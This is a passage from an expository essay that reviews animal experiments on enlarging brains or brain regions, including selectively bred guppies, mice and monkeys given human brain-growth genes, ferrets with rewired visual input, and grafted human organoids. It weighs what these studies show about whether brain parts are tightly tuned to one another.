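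Healy and Rowe also objected that the symbols changed size between training and the test. In training, the symbols on the four-symbol card were each half the area of those on the two-symbol card, so the total area was the same on both cards. In the test, all the symbols were the same size. Researchers often vary size like this to stop fish from using it as a cue in place of number. Any confusion this caused might have hidden a difference between the lines, but it is unlikely to have created one.

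The reply answers the point about hunger better than the one about exploration. A fish that ate every day had found the card with the food, but it had not necessarily visited the other card. A check on 24 fish could also miss a modest difference in appetite. Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014), in *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*, found that breeding for larger brains also produced a more "proactive" personality, meaning a more active response to new situations. That might help a fish in a maze even if it learned no better than others.

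Later experiments are a stronger answer because they used different rewards and tasks. Large-brained males learned a maze faster when the reward was a mate, which hunger can't explain. In 2018 Buechel and colleagues found that brain size also affected reversal learning, in which the rewarded option changes and the fish must unlearn its first choice.

But larger brains did not help with everything. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test*, a 2020 study, tested 96 females from the seventh generation. In serial reversal learning, the rewarded option changes repeatedly. An animal can relearn it from scratch each time, or work out that one failure means the rule has changed. Brain size did not predict which strategies the fish used. This result is compatible with large-brained fish learning each new rule somewhat faster, but it suggests that having about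 12% more neurons made them no better at discovering a general rule, which is closer to what people usually mean by intelligence.

Guppies with larger brains were also no better at recognising one another. De Meester, Brimaud and colleagues (2025), in *Individual recognition in guppies does not require large brains*, offered 48 fish a choice between a stranger and a companion they had shared a tank with for at least a year. The guppies preferred the companion, and brain size made no difference. In another experiment, 60 fish received food next to a particular guppy in 21 training sessions. Neither line learned to prefer that guppy, so this experiment could hardly have revealed an advantage for large brains.

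### Enlarging mainly the telencephalon

Fong and colleagues used nearly the same breeding design to change one part of the brain. They photographed each brain from four sides, estimated the volumes of six regions, and selected fish for a larger or smaller telencephalon relative to the rest of the brain. They also kept an unselected line from each of the three stocks. After four generations, the telencephalon was 10.1% larger in up-selected females than in down-selected females, and 9.5% larger in up-selected males than in down-selected males. No other region differed significantly, so the result counts as evidence for mosaic evolution.

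Neither the enlarged nor the reduced lines differed clearly from the unselected fish. By the best estimates, enlargement accounted for about two thirds of the gap between them in females and three quarters in males, which would make the enlarged telencephalon about 7% larger than normal, not 10%. Fong and colleagues also measured females from 16 wild populations in Trinidad. The enlarged lines had a larger average telencephalon than the wild fish, but most of the selected fish were within the natural range, and only one of the three enlarged lines went beyond it.

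Enlarging the telencephalon seemed to have fewer drawbacks than enlarging the whole brain. Females in the enlarged lines had as many young in their first brood as those in the reduced lines. In the next generation, *Experimental expansion of relative telencephalon size improves the main executive function abilities* (Triki, Fong and colleagues, 2023) found no difference in gut size, but males with an enlarged telencephalon had a relatively smaller optic tectum. The two regions may compete for energy, or the same early process may divide tissue between them. The fish also lived in comfortable conditions, so drawbacks that appear only when food is short could have gone unnoticed.

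### Flexibility, self-control and memory

Triki and colleagues tested whether a larger telencephalon improves executive functions, the abilities that let an animal control its behaviour in pursuit of a goal. They used 48 males from the fifth generation, half from lines bred for a larger telencephalon and half from lines bred for a smaller one.

The fish first learned that a red disc brought food and a yellow one did not. Fish can learn this kind of simple association even without a telencephalon, so the researchers used it as a comparison. They then rewarded yellow instead, to test how flexibly the fish could change what they had learned. To test self-control, they put food in a transparent tube with open ends. A fish succeeded if it swam round to an opening without first bumping into the wall. In the memory test, the fish had to follow an object as it moved behind a screen and remember where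 it was.

| Test | Enlarged telencephalon | Reduced telencephalon |
|---|---|---|
| Learned that red brings food | 79% of fish | 74% of fish |
| Learned that yellow now brings food | 63% of fish | 48% of fish |
| Reached the food without touching the tube | 37% of attempts | 32% of attempts |
| Found the hidden object | 60% of attempts | 49% of attempts |

The difference in the colour test was not significant, but the enlarged lines did better on all three executive tests. When the researchers combined these into one ranking, fish from the enlarged lines ranked 28% higher on average. Because the gain covered several abilities, it is better evidence of improved thinking than a gain on one maze.

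Each result is modest, though. In the memory test, guessing would find the hidden object half the time, and fish from the enlarged lines did only a little better than that, while the others did no better than guessing. The evidence for flexibility depends on the measure. More fish from the enlarged lines reached the standard for having learned the new colour, but the two groups did not differ significantly in the number of correct choices per round. In the tube test, fish from the enlarged lines improved over 11 attempts and the others got worse, so the gap by the end was larger than the average of five points.

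Other tests of the same lines found less evidence of an advantage. Boussard, Edlund and colleagues (2023), in *No Sex-Specific Effects of Artificial Selection for Relative Telencephalon Size*, also gave the fish a detour task. Telencephalon size had no significant effect on how fast the fish solved it or on how often they chose correctly between two locations. In *Brain morphology correlates of learning and cognitive flexibility in a fish species*, third-generation females from the different lines did not differ in performance. But they did not differ in telencephalon size either, so the breeding had not yet produced the difference needed for the test. Among individual females, those with a relatively larger telencephalon tended to perform better.

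### Escaping a predator

*Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals* describes a more natural test with 121 shoals of eight fish. The researchers released each shoal into a Y-shaped maze with a model of a pike cichlid, a fish that eats guppies, in one arm. They timed how long five of the eight fish took to enter the other arm. Shoals with enlarged telencephalons were 32.8% faster, averaging 50 seconds compared with 75 for shoals with reduced ones.

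Accuracy did not differ significantly between the faster and slower shoals. About four in five fish from each line chose the safe arm first. This suggests that the fish with enlarged telencephalons were not merely hasty, because hasty decisions usually lead to more mistakes. But avoiding a large predator in plain view is easy, so the test could not reveal much about accuracy.

The shoals with faster times in the maze also swam faster, which could explain their times without quicker thinking. The researchers doubt this because the same shoals had swum no faster in an open arena. But a fish might swim faster only when it is afraid, so the open arena doesn't fully rule out a difference in speed. *Relative telencephalon size does not affect collective motion in the guppy*, which reported the open-arena experiment, also found no difference in how the shoals moved together. Extra telencephalon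 may add little to shoaling, because fish can stay together by following simple rules, such as approaching a distant neighbour and moving away from one that is too close.

### What a 10% difference can reveal about tuning

These experiments count against the strongest form of the tuning argument, that enlarging any one part of the brain makes an animal worse at thinking. The fish with enlarged telencephalons did better on several tests and significantly worse on none. They did better on tests that relied on sight despite having a smaller optic tectum, though a more sensitive test of vision might still reveal a loss.

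But Triki and colleagues compared enlarged lines with reduced ones, not with unselected fish, and the toy formula shows why this matters. Let *x* be the size of the telencephalon and *y* the size of the rest of the brain, and suppose that *x* is 7% above normal in one line and 3% below normal in the other, which is close to the estimates of Fong and colleagues. The enlarged line then outperforms unselected fish only if *k*, the tightness of the tuning, is below about 15, but it outperforms the reduced line whenever *k* is below about 27.

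If *k* were 20, for instance, performance would be −0.024 in the enlarged line, −0.049 in the reduced line and zero in unselected fish. Both changes would have done harm, but the enlarged line would still outperform the reduced one. If both lines were equally far from normal in proportional terms, their mismatch penalties would cancel out in the comparison, and the enlarged line would perform better however tight the tuning was. Comparing the two lines can therefore show that telencephalon size matters, but it is a poor way to detect mismatch.

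Triki and colleagues also found that individual fish with relatively larger telencephalons tended to be better at finding the hidden object. This is a little more evidence that the brain's parts aren't tightly tuned, since if they were, fish with a telencephalon of about normal size should do best. But the researchers had brain measurements and memory scores for only 44 fish, so they could easily have missed a decline among the few with the largest telencephalons.

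Guppies bred this way also had several chances to avoid a harmful mismatch between the telencephalon and the rest of the brain. The telencephalon was larger as each fish grew up, so its connections with other regions could develop to suit its size. Fish also keep producing new neurons throughout life, which may let them adjust more than mammals can. Only pairs that survived and bred successfully contributed young to the next generation, so genetic variants that badly damaged the brain would tend to disappear. Variants that helped the rest of the brain work with a larger telencephalon could also have become more common, although four or five generations is little time for that. If someone enlarged one region of a human brain in a single step, only development could help prevent a mismatch.

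The size of the change limits the conclusion most. In the toy formula, doubling one part is a net gain only if *k* is below about 1.4. Even if later tests show that guppies with an enlarged telencephalon outperform unselected ones, doubling the frontal cortex, as Yudkowsky describes, could still do serious harm.

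## Animals given human brain-growth genes

Selective breeding enlarges brains by combining many genetic variants, most of them unidentified. A genetic engineer would more likely change one gene at a time. Researchers have done this in mice, ferrets and monkeys, using genes that may have helped make the human cortex large or densely connected. In one respect, these experiments are a harder test of the tuning argument than breeding is, because the change is made in a single step and none of the animal's ancestors had it.

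### How dividing cells set the size of the cortex

Neurons do not divide, so their number depends on the progenitor cells that produce them. *Developmental overproduction of cortical superficial neurons impairs adult auditory cortical processing* (Merkler, Ip and Sakata, 2025) attributes the number of neurons in the cortex mainly to how long neuron production lasts and how quickly neurons form. Production takes about a week in mice and more than four months in humans.

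Early in development, progenitors mostly make more progenitors. One extra doubling at this stage doubles the number of neurons if each progenitor still produces as many neurons as before. A threefold difference, like the one between human and chimpanzee brains, would take fewer than two extra doublings.

Extra divisions later on add neurons less evenly across the layers of the cortex. According to *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, radial glia, the stem cells of the growing cortex, usually divide into one new radial glial cell and a more specialised cell, often a basal progenitor. Basal progenitors can divide again before their descendants become neurons. Deep-layer neurons form first and upper-layer neurons form later, when production relies more on basal progenitors, so extra basal progenitors add mostly upper-layer neurons.

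For example, suppose a radial glial cell produces 10 basal progenitors one after another, and each divides into two neurons. The first five supply 10 neurons to the deep layers, and the last five supply 10 to the upper layers. If each of the last five divides once more before making neurons, the upper layers get 20 neurons and the deep layers still get 10. The total rises from 20 to 30, and the upper layers' share rises from half to two thirds. If only one of those five divides again, the upper layers get 12 neurons instead of 10, an increase of 20%. A gene that acts on basal progenitors can therefore change the proportions of the cortex as well as its size.

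### *ARHGAP11B* in mice, ferrets and marmosets

Only humans have the gene *ARHGAP11B*, which arose through the partial duplication of an older gene after the human and chimpanzee lines separated. *Human-specific gene ARHGAP11B promotes basal progenitor amplification and neocortex expansion* reports that the gene made basal progenitors multiply in embryonic mice. The mouse cortex is normally smooth, but it developed folds in about half of the treated cases, according to *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly*.

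Ferrets naturally have a folded cortex. In *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex*, Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues (2018) switched on ARHGAP11B in ferret embryos. Neuron production lasted longer, and the upper layers of the cortex gained neurons. The gene also greatly increased the number of basal radial glia, which it had not done in mice. These progenitor cells are probably very important for building a large cortex.

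The early mouse and ferret experiments switched the gene on only briefly and at artificially high levels. In 2020, researchers gave marmosets, which are small monkeys, the gene along with the human DNA sequence that controls it, which brought its activity closer to the human level. *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* reports that the marmosets' neocortex became larger and more folded, with more upper-layer neurons. The researchers studied only fetuses, so nobody knows how a marmoset with this gene would think.

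Researchers have tested thinking only in mice. MPI-CBG's *Human-specific gene makes mice smarter* describes mice that Lei Xing and others produced at the Dresden institute in 2021, again with the gene active at a natural level. Their neocortex was larger than normal and had more upper-layer neurons, and both differences lasted into adulthood. The adults were less anxious and had more flexible memories, meaning they adapted better when something they had learned no longer applied.

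This is the best evidence that enlarging the cortex with a human gene can improve an animal's thinking, but the mice's lower anxiety makes it harder to interpret. A calm mouse may explore more and so do better on some memory tests without having a better memory. Lower anxiety could also be harmful outside the laboratory, since a less fearful mouse is more likely to encounter predators.

### HARE5 and other genetic switches

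Many genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees lie outside the genes, in stretches of DNA that control when and how strongly genes act. Enhancers are stretches that increase a gene's activity. Some stayed almost unchanged for most of mammalian evolution and then changed in humans. One of these, HARE5, controls *Fzd8*, the gene for a receptor that lets cells respond to the Wnt family of growth signals.

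Duke University's *Evolving a Bigger Brain With Human DNA* (2015) reports that mouse embryos with the human version of HARE5 had brains 12% larger by the end of pregnancy than embryos with the chimpanzee version. But the researchers had added extra copies of *Fzd8* controlled by one version or the other, and *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* notes that they did not establish how many copies each mouse carried or where in the genome the copies were inserted. Differences in copy number or location, rather than the human sequence, may therefore explain some of the 12%.

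Liu, Mosti and colleagues (2025), in *A human-specific enhancer fine-tunes radial glia potency and corticogenesis*, largely avoided this problem by replacing the mouse's own HARE5 with the human one. The radial glia first made more copies of themselves and later produced more neurons. The Debrief reports a 6.5% increase in brain size. A referee in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2025) put the increase at about 2–3%, and contrasted it with the 5–10% loss when the researchers deleted the enhancer. Either figure is much smaller than the 2015 experiment had suggested.

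Regions of these mice's brains also worked more independently of one another, which might help or harm thinking. According to ZME Science, behavioural tests were still under way in May 2025. So far, the HARE5 mice are evidence that a small genetic change can enlarge a cortex, but not that the larger cortex works better.

Studies of other human sequences leave the same gap. In *Species-specific chromatin architecture and neurogenesis mediated by a human enhancer*, Mosti, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the human version of the enhancer HAR1984 promotes neuron production. *A Human‐Specific De Novo Gene Promotes Cortical Expansion and Folding* reports that *SP0535*, a gene unique to humans, thickened the cortex of some mouse embryos, mainly towards the front, but that brain weight did not change significantly.

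Neuroscience News' *Genetic Switch May Be Key to Human Brain's Unique Abilities* reports that removing the enhancer HAR123 from mice made them worse at adapting to new conditions. All mammals have some version of HAR123, so the experiment shows that mice need theirs to adapt normally, but not that the human version would make them more intelligent.

### *SRGAP2C* and extra connections

The gene *SRGAP2C* affects the brain's connections more than its size. It appeared about two to three million years ago as an incomplete copy of *SRGAP2A*, a gene whose protein controls how synapses (the contacts between neurons) form and mature. The copy interferes with the original, so neurons form more synapses, and these take longer to mature.

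Schmidt, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *A human-specific modifier of cortical connectivity and circuit function*, used a modified rabies virus to trace the extra connections in mice. The virus spreads backwards from a neuron to the cells that send it signals. Upper-layer neurons with the human gene received signals from more cells in the cortex, both nearby and in distant areas, but not from more cells in the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses.

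The neurons also responded more reliably. When the researchers vibrated a rod against the mice's whiskers, about 34% of upper-layer neurons became more active in mice with the gene, compared with 23% in ordinary mice. The neurons were quieter than normal between vibrations, so the signal stood out better, even though more connections could have added noise.

The researchers then trained 20 ordinary mice and 18 with the gene to tell two rough surfaces apart with their whiskers. In one session a day for 50 days, each mouse had to lick one of two spouts, depending on the surface. About 90% of the mice with the gene learned the task, compared with 60% of the others. The difference was barely statistically significant, and would not have been if one more ordinary mouse had learned the task. But the mice with the gene also improved faster from session to session, and the result was similar in two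 separate batches of animals.

Better touch is one possible explanation, and better rule learning is another. In an earlier phase of training, the reward alternated between left and right, so a mouse could succeed without feeling the surfaces. Mice with the gene mastered that phase in fewer sessions, although the surfaces were present and could have helped them.

Meng, Lin and colleagues put the same gene into monkeys (*Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys*, 2023). The monkeys' synapses matured late, as in mice, but the monkeys also had more neurons in the deep layers of the cortex and did better on a test of hand skill. This makes it more likely that the gene can help a primate brain, though hand skill is only a small part of intelligence.

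### Macaques with human *MCPH1*

People with two faulty copies of the gene *MCPH1* have very small brains and an intellectual disability. The human version differs from other primates' versions and is more active after birth. In *Transgenic rhesus monkeys carrying the human MCPH1 gene copies show human-like neoteny*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2019) used a virus to insert the human version into rhesus macaque embryos, thinking it might enlarge the monkeys' brains.

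The researchers scanned five monkeys with the added human gene and six without it, and the two groups ended up with brains of similar size. Losing the gene shrinks the brain in the human disorder, but adding such a gene may not enlarge one. A brain may need the gene to reach its normal size and still not grow any larger when the gene is more active.

The monkeys' brains developed more slowly. Grey matter volume in the cortex peaked 164 days later than in ordinary macaques. In the frontal lobe of two fetuses with the gene, 20% and 60% of cells were mature neurons, compared with 80% in ordinary fetuses of the same age. Human brains also mature slowly, and Shi and colleagues suggest that the delay gave experience more time to shape the connections in the monkeys' brains.

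In a memory test, each monkey saw a coloured shape on a touch screen and had to pick it out after a delay of up to 32 seconds. The monkeys with the gene chose correctly more often and responded faster. Nine aspects of their everyday behaviour, including feeding, sleep and self-injury, were also normal.

The project produced 11 monkeys or fetuses with the gene, but two were miscarried twins, one died of an unknown cause at 76 days old, and the researchers killed three as fetuses to study their brains. At most five were alive to take the memory test. Running more trials on the same few monkeys can't rule out that they happened to be good at the task for reasons other than the gene.

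Upbringing may have mattered too. People raised all the surviving monkeys with the gene, but three of the six scanned controls grew up with their mothers. Upbringing made no difference to brain volume, but it could affect how a monkey handles a touch screen. Shi and colleagues describe the cognitive results as preliminary.

### Mice with too many upper-layer neurons

In 2014, Wei-Qun Fang and others gave mice extra cortical neurons without using a human gene. They injected a chemical, XAV939, into the brains of mouse embryos 14.5 days after conception, when progenitors are about to produce upper-layer neurons. The chemical makes the progenitors multiply for a short time. As adults, the mice groomed themselves excessively and had trouble with social behaviour, a combination researchers often treat as a mouse counterpart of autism.

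Fang and Yuste (2017), in *Overproduction of Neurons Is Correlated with Enhanced Cortical Ensembles*, later found an apparent benefit. Treated mice had about a fifth more upper-layer neurons in a small square of visual cortex than controls (an average of 186, compared with 154), and these neurons formed more groups that fired together.

Eight treated mice and eight controls then learned to lick left or right for water depending on whether a striped pattern was vertical or horizontal. The two groups learned at similar rates. When the researchers tilted the stripes by 15 to 25 degrees, mice that noticed the change tended to stop licking, and the treated mice stopped more often.

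Fang and Yuste interpret this as sharper vision. But both groups may have seen the tilt equally well, and the treated mice may have been less willing to apply what they had learned to a slightly different pattern, which would hardly count as greater intelligence.

The treated mice did worse on a hearing test. Merkler and colleagues trained 16 treated mice and 11 controls to lick when they heard a burst of noise. The treated mice missed more sounds and reacted more slowly. Their auditory thalamus responded normally, so the problem was probably in the cortex, where excitatory neurons fired less and had fewer working connections with one another. The researchers generally knew which mice had received the chemical. This could have biased the results, although a machine recorded the licks.

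Merkler and colleagues suggest that extra neurons may give the cortex more distinct patterns for representing similar sights, without making it better at detecting a faint sound. If so, the same enlargement could help with one task and harm another.

These mice also offer evidence on whether a growing brain will fit its parts together at any size. At 18 days after birth, excitatory synapses in the upper layers were unusually strong relative to inhibitory ones, which reduce neurons' activity. By 60 days, the excitatory synapses were unusually weak relative to the inhibitory ones. The brain reacted to the extra neurons, but it seems to have overcorrected.

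Some autistic people may have a similar surplus of neurons. *Mechanisms of brain overgrowth in autism spectrum disorder with macrocephaly* cites a post-mortem study that found 67% more neurons in the prefrontal cortex of autistic boys. It also cites studies that found changes in supporting cells, so the surplus may be only one of several differences.

### Why similar changes had different effects

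The most useful comparison is between the *ARHGAP11B* mice and the XAV939 mice. Both gained upper-layer neurons, but only the XAV939 mice are known to show autism-like behaviour. This suggests that behaviour depends on more than the number of upper-layer neurons.

| Change | What the cortex gained | How the change reached the brain | Reported benefit | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ARHGAP11B* in mice | Size and upper-layer neurons | Inherited gene at a natural level | More flexible memory | None clear, but less anxiety |
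| XAV939 in mice | Upper-layer neurons | One injection before birth | Finer visual discrimination | Poor hearing, social problems, excessive grooming |
| *SRGAP2C* in mice | Connections within the cortex | Inherited gene in excitatory neurons | Faster learning about surfaces | None |
| *MCPH1* in macaques | A longer period of development | Several gene copies, active throughout the body | Better short-term memory | None clear in surviving animals |

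Timing may explain part of the contrast. An inherited gene acts whenever its control sequence switches it on, so the rest of the cortex develops alongside the extra neurons from the start. The injection added neurons over a short period, after many other brain regions had finished producing theirs. Those regions therefore had less chance to make the adjustments described in the tuning argument.

The balance between excitation and inhibition may matter as much. *SRGAP2C* increases both excitatory and inhibitory synapses, and mice carrying it had quieter, more selective neurons. In the XAV939 mice, the balance shifted first one way and then the other. Yudkowsky feared a similar mismatch, but between large regions such as the frontal and parietal cortex rather than between kinds of synapse.

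A simpler explanation is that XAV939 does other damage. It dampens Wnt signals, which cells use for many purposes besides making neurons. The human HARE5 also leads to more neurons, but it does so by increasing the activity of a Wnt receptor. These opposite changes can therefore both enlarge the cortex, but they may have different side effects. To separate the effect of extra neurons from the effect of the chemical, researchers would have to produce the same surplus in several ways and give all the mice the same tests.

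The gains are also too narrow to show that any of these animals became more intelligent in general. A mouse that distinguishes surfaces better, or a macaque that remembers a shape for half a minute, has improved at one task. Only the *ARHGAP11B* result includes both a measured enlargement of the cortex and a change in memory.

### Whether human genes test a larger human brain

No mouse ancestor carried the human gene *ARHGAP11B*, so selection never adapted the rest of the mouse brain to it. Mice given the gene still did well on memory tests, which is good evidence against the extreme view that brain parts are so tightly tuned that any foreign change does harm.

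Researchers chose the human genes they tested in mice because those genes belong to a brain that works. Natural selection kept them and presumably eliminated many other mutations that also made neural progenitor cells divide. A new mutation meant to enlarge the human brain would not have been through that selection, so it would probably be less likely to succeed than the human genes were in mice.

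A mouse brain also has more room to grow than a human brain. It weighs less than half a gram, so a few per cent more tissue hardly lengthens its fibres or delays its signals. Larger rodents and primates show that bigger mammalian brains can work, and at what proportions, but there is no primate brain larger than a human's to provide the same evidence for humans.

Increasing the dose of a growth gene that humans already have would be a fairer test of going beyond the human brain. Something similar occurs naturally in people with the 1q21.1 duplication, who tend to have larger brains but lower test scores. The duplication can add copies of *NOTCH2NL*, another human gene that increases the output of progenitors. It also includes other genes, so *NOTCH2NL* may not be the cause of the lower scores, but these people are closer than any mouse or macaque to the case of a human brain with extra growth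 genes.

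## Rewired ferrets and monkeys given colour vision

Mice may have coped well with the human gene *ARHGAP11B* because the parts of a brain adjust to one another as they grow. This adjustment is the most serious difficulty for the tuning argument. Researchers have tested how far it goes by routing signals from the eyes to the part of the brain that handles sound, adding a new pigment to the eye, and growing one species' neurons in another species' brain.

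### How growing parts adjust to one another

The simplest form of adjustment is the death of surplus neurons. As Pallas (2017) explains in *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry*, embryos produce many more neurons than adults keep. A neuron's survival depends partly on whether there is room in the region it sends fibres to, and the neurons in that region need incoming fibres to survive.

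Surplus neurons in one region can keep it matched to its target as the target grows, until the surplus runs out. Suppose a region produces 200 neurons, but its target has room for only 100, so half of them die. If a mutation doubles the size of the target, all 200 can survive, and the two regions match again without a second mutation. If the target triples, it has room for 300 neurons but only 200 are available, and part of the target may die for lack of input. Doubling the first region instead would change little, because the target would still have room for only 100.

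Growing fibres also compete for connections, as in Deacon's displacement hypothesis. When researchers transplanted a third eye onto tadpoles, its fibres competed successfully with those of the other two eyes for space in the optic tectum. Fibres from different eyes settled in separate stripes, like those in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. No frog's ancestors had three eyes, so the tectum can't have evolved to handle a third.

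Activity then refines the connections. Connections between neurons that are often active together become stronger, while little-used ones weaken. Neighbouring points in the retina, the light-sensitive layer of the eye, often receive similar light, so their signals tend to coincide and can strengthen connections to the same target cell. Even before an animal opens its eyes, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina and help refine these connections.

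Pallas and Barbara Finlay, one of the biologists behind concerted evolution, removed half of the superior colliculus in newborn hamsters. This midbrain region receives signals from the eyes, so twice as many fibres competed for each remaining neuron. Fibres from the whole retina squeezed into the remaining half, but they branched less than usual, and some went to other regions. Individual neurons still responded to a normal-sized patch of the visual field, and they responded most strongly to objects of the usual size and speed. In a later experiment, researchers blocked a receptor that helps activity strengthen connections, and the neurons responded to abnormally large patches.

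In the toy formula, a twofold mismatch carries a penalty of 0.48*k*, but these neurons' responses showed no sign of this penalty. The hamsters may still have lost something, since half as many neurons had to cover the whole visual field. Some regions are less adaptable. Most cells in the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes die if the primary visual cortex is missing. Pallas suggests that neurons with several possible targets cope better with losing one of them.

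### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

The neuroscientist Mriganka Sur and others redirected visual signals in newborn ferrets. They damaged a midbrain region that fibres from the retina normally reach, and cut off the sound signals to the auditory thalamus. Some of the retinal fibres grew into the auditory thalamus instead. The auditory thalamus still sent fibres to the auditory cortex, which now received signals from the eyes.

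Roe, Pallas and colleagues reported in *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* that the auditory cortex of these ferrets developed a map of visual space in place of its usual map of sound frequencies. Many neurons in this cortex also responded best to lines at a particular angle, as is typical of the visual cortex.

In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) compared the arrangement of neurons in the rewired auditory cortex with that in the normal visual cortex. In the visual cortex, neurons that respond most strongly to lines at the same angle form patches, and patches for different angles meet at points called pinwheel centres. The researchers also injected a tracer at single points in the cortex to find the clusters of cells connected to those points.

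| | Normal visual cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal auditory cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for particular angles | Strong | Equally strong | No visual response |
| Pinwheel centres per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | None |
| Clusters connected to one point | 12 | 12 | 4 |

The surgeons had not touched the connections within the cortex, so the new input must have changed how those connections developed. But the rewired cortex only partly matched normal visual cortex. The patches were larger and less regular, and Roe, Pallas and colleagues found in *Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets* (1992) that neurons responded to larger areas of the visual field.

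Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur then tested whether the ferrets experienced these signals as light or as sound, as Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes. The researchers rewired only one half of each ferret's brain. They trained the ferrets to go left when the normal half received a light and right when they heard a sound. When the researchers then showed a light to the rewired half, the ferrets went left, treating it as a light even though the auditory cortex processed it.

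Destroying the normal visual relay on the rewired side made little difference to how well the ferrets detected lights. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex as well, the ferrets could detect sounds but hardly any lights on that side. Using the rewired pathway, the ferrets could also distinguish wide stripes from narrow ones, although their vision through it was less sharp than normal.

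Rewiring also damaged hearing. According to Pallas, neurons in the rewired cortex needed louder sounds to respond, and each responded to a wider range of frequencies. The orderly map of frequencies had almost disappeared. Sound frequency varies along one dimension and visual space has two, so one sheet of cortex may be unable to hold both maps well.

Mao and Pallas (2013), in *Cross-Modal Plasticity Results in Increased Inhibition in Primary Auditory Cortical Areas*, tested whether a loss of inhibition had caused the poor hearing. They found more inhibition than normal. When they blocked it with a drug, the neurons responded to an even wider range of frequencies, and some that had seemed to respond only to sound also responded to visual signals. The extra inhibition was probably an adjustment to the new input that limited the damage, but it didn't restore normal hearing.

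Makin and Krakauer (2023) argue in *Against cortical reorganisation* that many scientists have read too much into the ferret experiments. The visual and auditory areas have similar circuits, in which signals arrive from the thalamus, local connections amplify them and inhibition sharpens them. Detecting a light may need only these general operations, so the auditory cortex could have done this without gaining a new kind of computation. Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur had suggested something similar. Makin and Krakauer add that nobody knows what would have happened if the signals had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which lacks this sensory layout.

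This criticism only partly helps the tuning argument. If many areas of cortex run the same general-purpose circuit, they should tolerate unfamiliar inputs fairly well. But Yudkowsky's main example was the frontal cortex, which the ferret experiments did not involve.

### A third pigment for mice and monkeys

Animals see colour by comparing signals from cone cells, which contain pigments sensitive to different wavelengths. Most mammals have two cone pigments, while people usually have three. To see new colours, an animal needs an extra pigment and a brain that can use the resulting signals. If the brain had to evolve new circuits first, adding a pigment would not let the animal see new colours.

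UCSB's *Genetic Modification Enables Mice to See New Colors* (2007) describes how Gerald Jacobs, Jeremy Nathans and others gave mice the gene for a human pigment sensitive to long wavelengths. The human gene replaced a mouse pigment gene on the X chromosome. Females have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one of them off, so females with one human and one mouse version had some cones with the human pigment and others with the mouse pigment.

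The researchers lit three panels, one in a different colour, and rewarded the mouse with a drop of soy milk for picking the odd one out. Mice with both kinds of cone chose correctly in 80% of trials, while ordinary mice did so in one in three, the rate expected from guessing. The mice needed thousands of training trials to learn the task, according to Phillips in *New clues to why we see red*, and two mice with both kinds of cone never learned it. Those two had a less even mixture of cones, which may be why they failed.

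The mice had the pigment from early life, so their brains could develop around it. In *Gene therapy for red–green colour blindness in adult primates*, Mancuso, Hauswirth and colleagues (2009) treated two adult male squirrel monkeys, whose brains had developed without the new pigment. Males of this species are red-green colour-blind. The researchers injected behind the retina a virus carrying a human pigment gene, and an estimated 15–36% of one type of cone began making the pigment.

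Each monkey had to touch a patch of coloured dots among grey ones to earn juice. The dots varied in size and brightness, so the monkeys could find the patch only by its colour. Before treatment, they took this test in 16 hues, three times over, for more than a year. Even with this practice, they could never tell a certain blue-green or a certain red-violet from grey.

About 20 weeks after the injections, both monkeys began to see these colours. They could also tell the blue-green from the red-violet, so they had not simply become more sensitive to red light. To see the colours, they still needed them to be more than two and a half times as far from grey as a female monkey with natural three-colour vision did. The improvement lasted throughout the reported testing, which covered more than two years. A monkey injected with an earlier, weaker version of the virus had shown no improvement when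 tested a year later, which suggests that the injection itself did not cause the change.

The new ability appeared at about the time the pigment becomes plentiful. Mancuso and colleagues concluded that the brain had not needed rewiring, and suggested that it used circuits the monkeys already had for telling blue from yellow. Such a circuit compares short-wavelength cones with the other cones around them. Once some of those other cones contained the new pigment, circuits that had always responded alike would respond differently from one another to red and green light, and this difference would carry the new information.

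The monkeys' brains were also better prepared for a third pigment than they might seem. Some female squirrel monkeys naturally have three pigments, and males inherit nearly all the same genes for brain development, so selection has already acted on squirrel monkey brains that receive signals from three pigments. Mice are better evidence against tight tuning because their ancestors did not have three-pigment vision. But the tests in both species measured colour vision, and could have missed a loss in some other ability.

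Results in people have been more mixed. In achromatopsia, the cones do not work from birth and the person sees no colour. *A demonstration of cone function plasticity after gene therapy in achromatopsia* reports on four treated children aged 10 to 15, two of whom showed strong evidence of new cone signals in the visual cortex. In a trial described in *Gene Therapy for Achromatopsia*, six of 23 patients showed a positive response in colour vision. It is hard to tell how much the failures were due to cones that still didn't work and how much to brains that had developed without cone signals.

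### Neurons from another species

A graft is a closer parallel to enlarging part of a brain than a new pigment is, because it adds brain tissue rather than changing the signals the brain receives. In *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids*, Revah, Gore and colleagues (2022) grew small clumps of human cortical tissue from stem cells and put them into the cortex of newborn rats. The rats lacked a normal immune system, so they did not reject the tissue.

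The human grafts in the rats' brains grew ninefold in three months. Fibres from the rats' thalamus and cortex connected to the human neurons, some of which became active when the researchers moved the rats' whiskers. The human neurons also sent fibres through the rats' brains. The rats learned to seek water when the researchers signalled that it was available by activating these neurons with light. The human tissue worked this way without forming the usual layers of a cortex.

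The rats showed no clear problems with memory or movement, which counts against the idea that a brain will fail if foreign tissue is added to one region. But Revah and colleagues did not report that the rats became more intelligent, even though the graft had joined a circuit in their brains.

Later experiments used adult hosts. *Multimodal monitoring of human cortical organoids implanted in mice reveal functional connection* reports that human tissue in the cortex of adult mice responded to visual stimuli in step with the surrounding mouse tissue. Grafts in the injured visual system of adult rats also responded to what the rats saw, according to *From Brain Organoids to Translational Neurology*, a 2026 review. Adult brains can still connect to new tissue, although these experiments don't show how useful the connections are.

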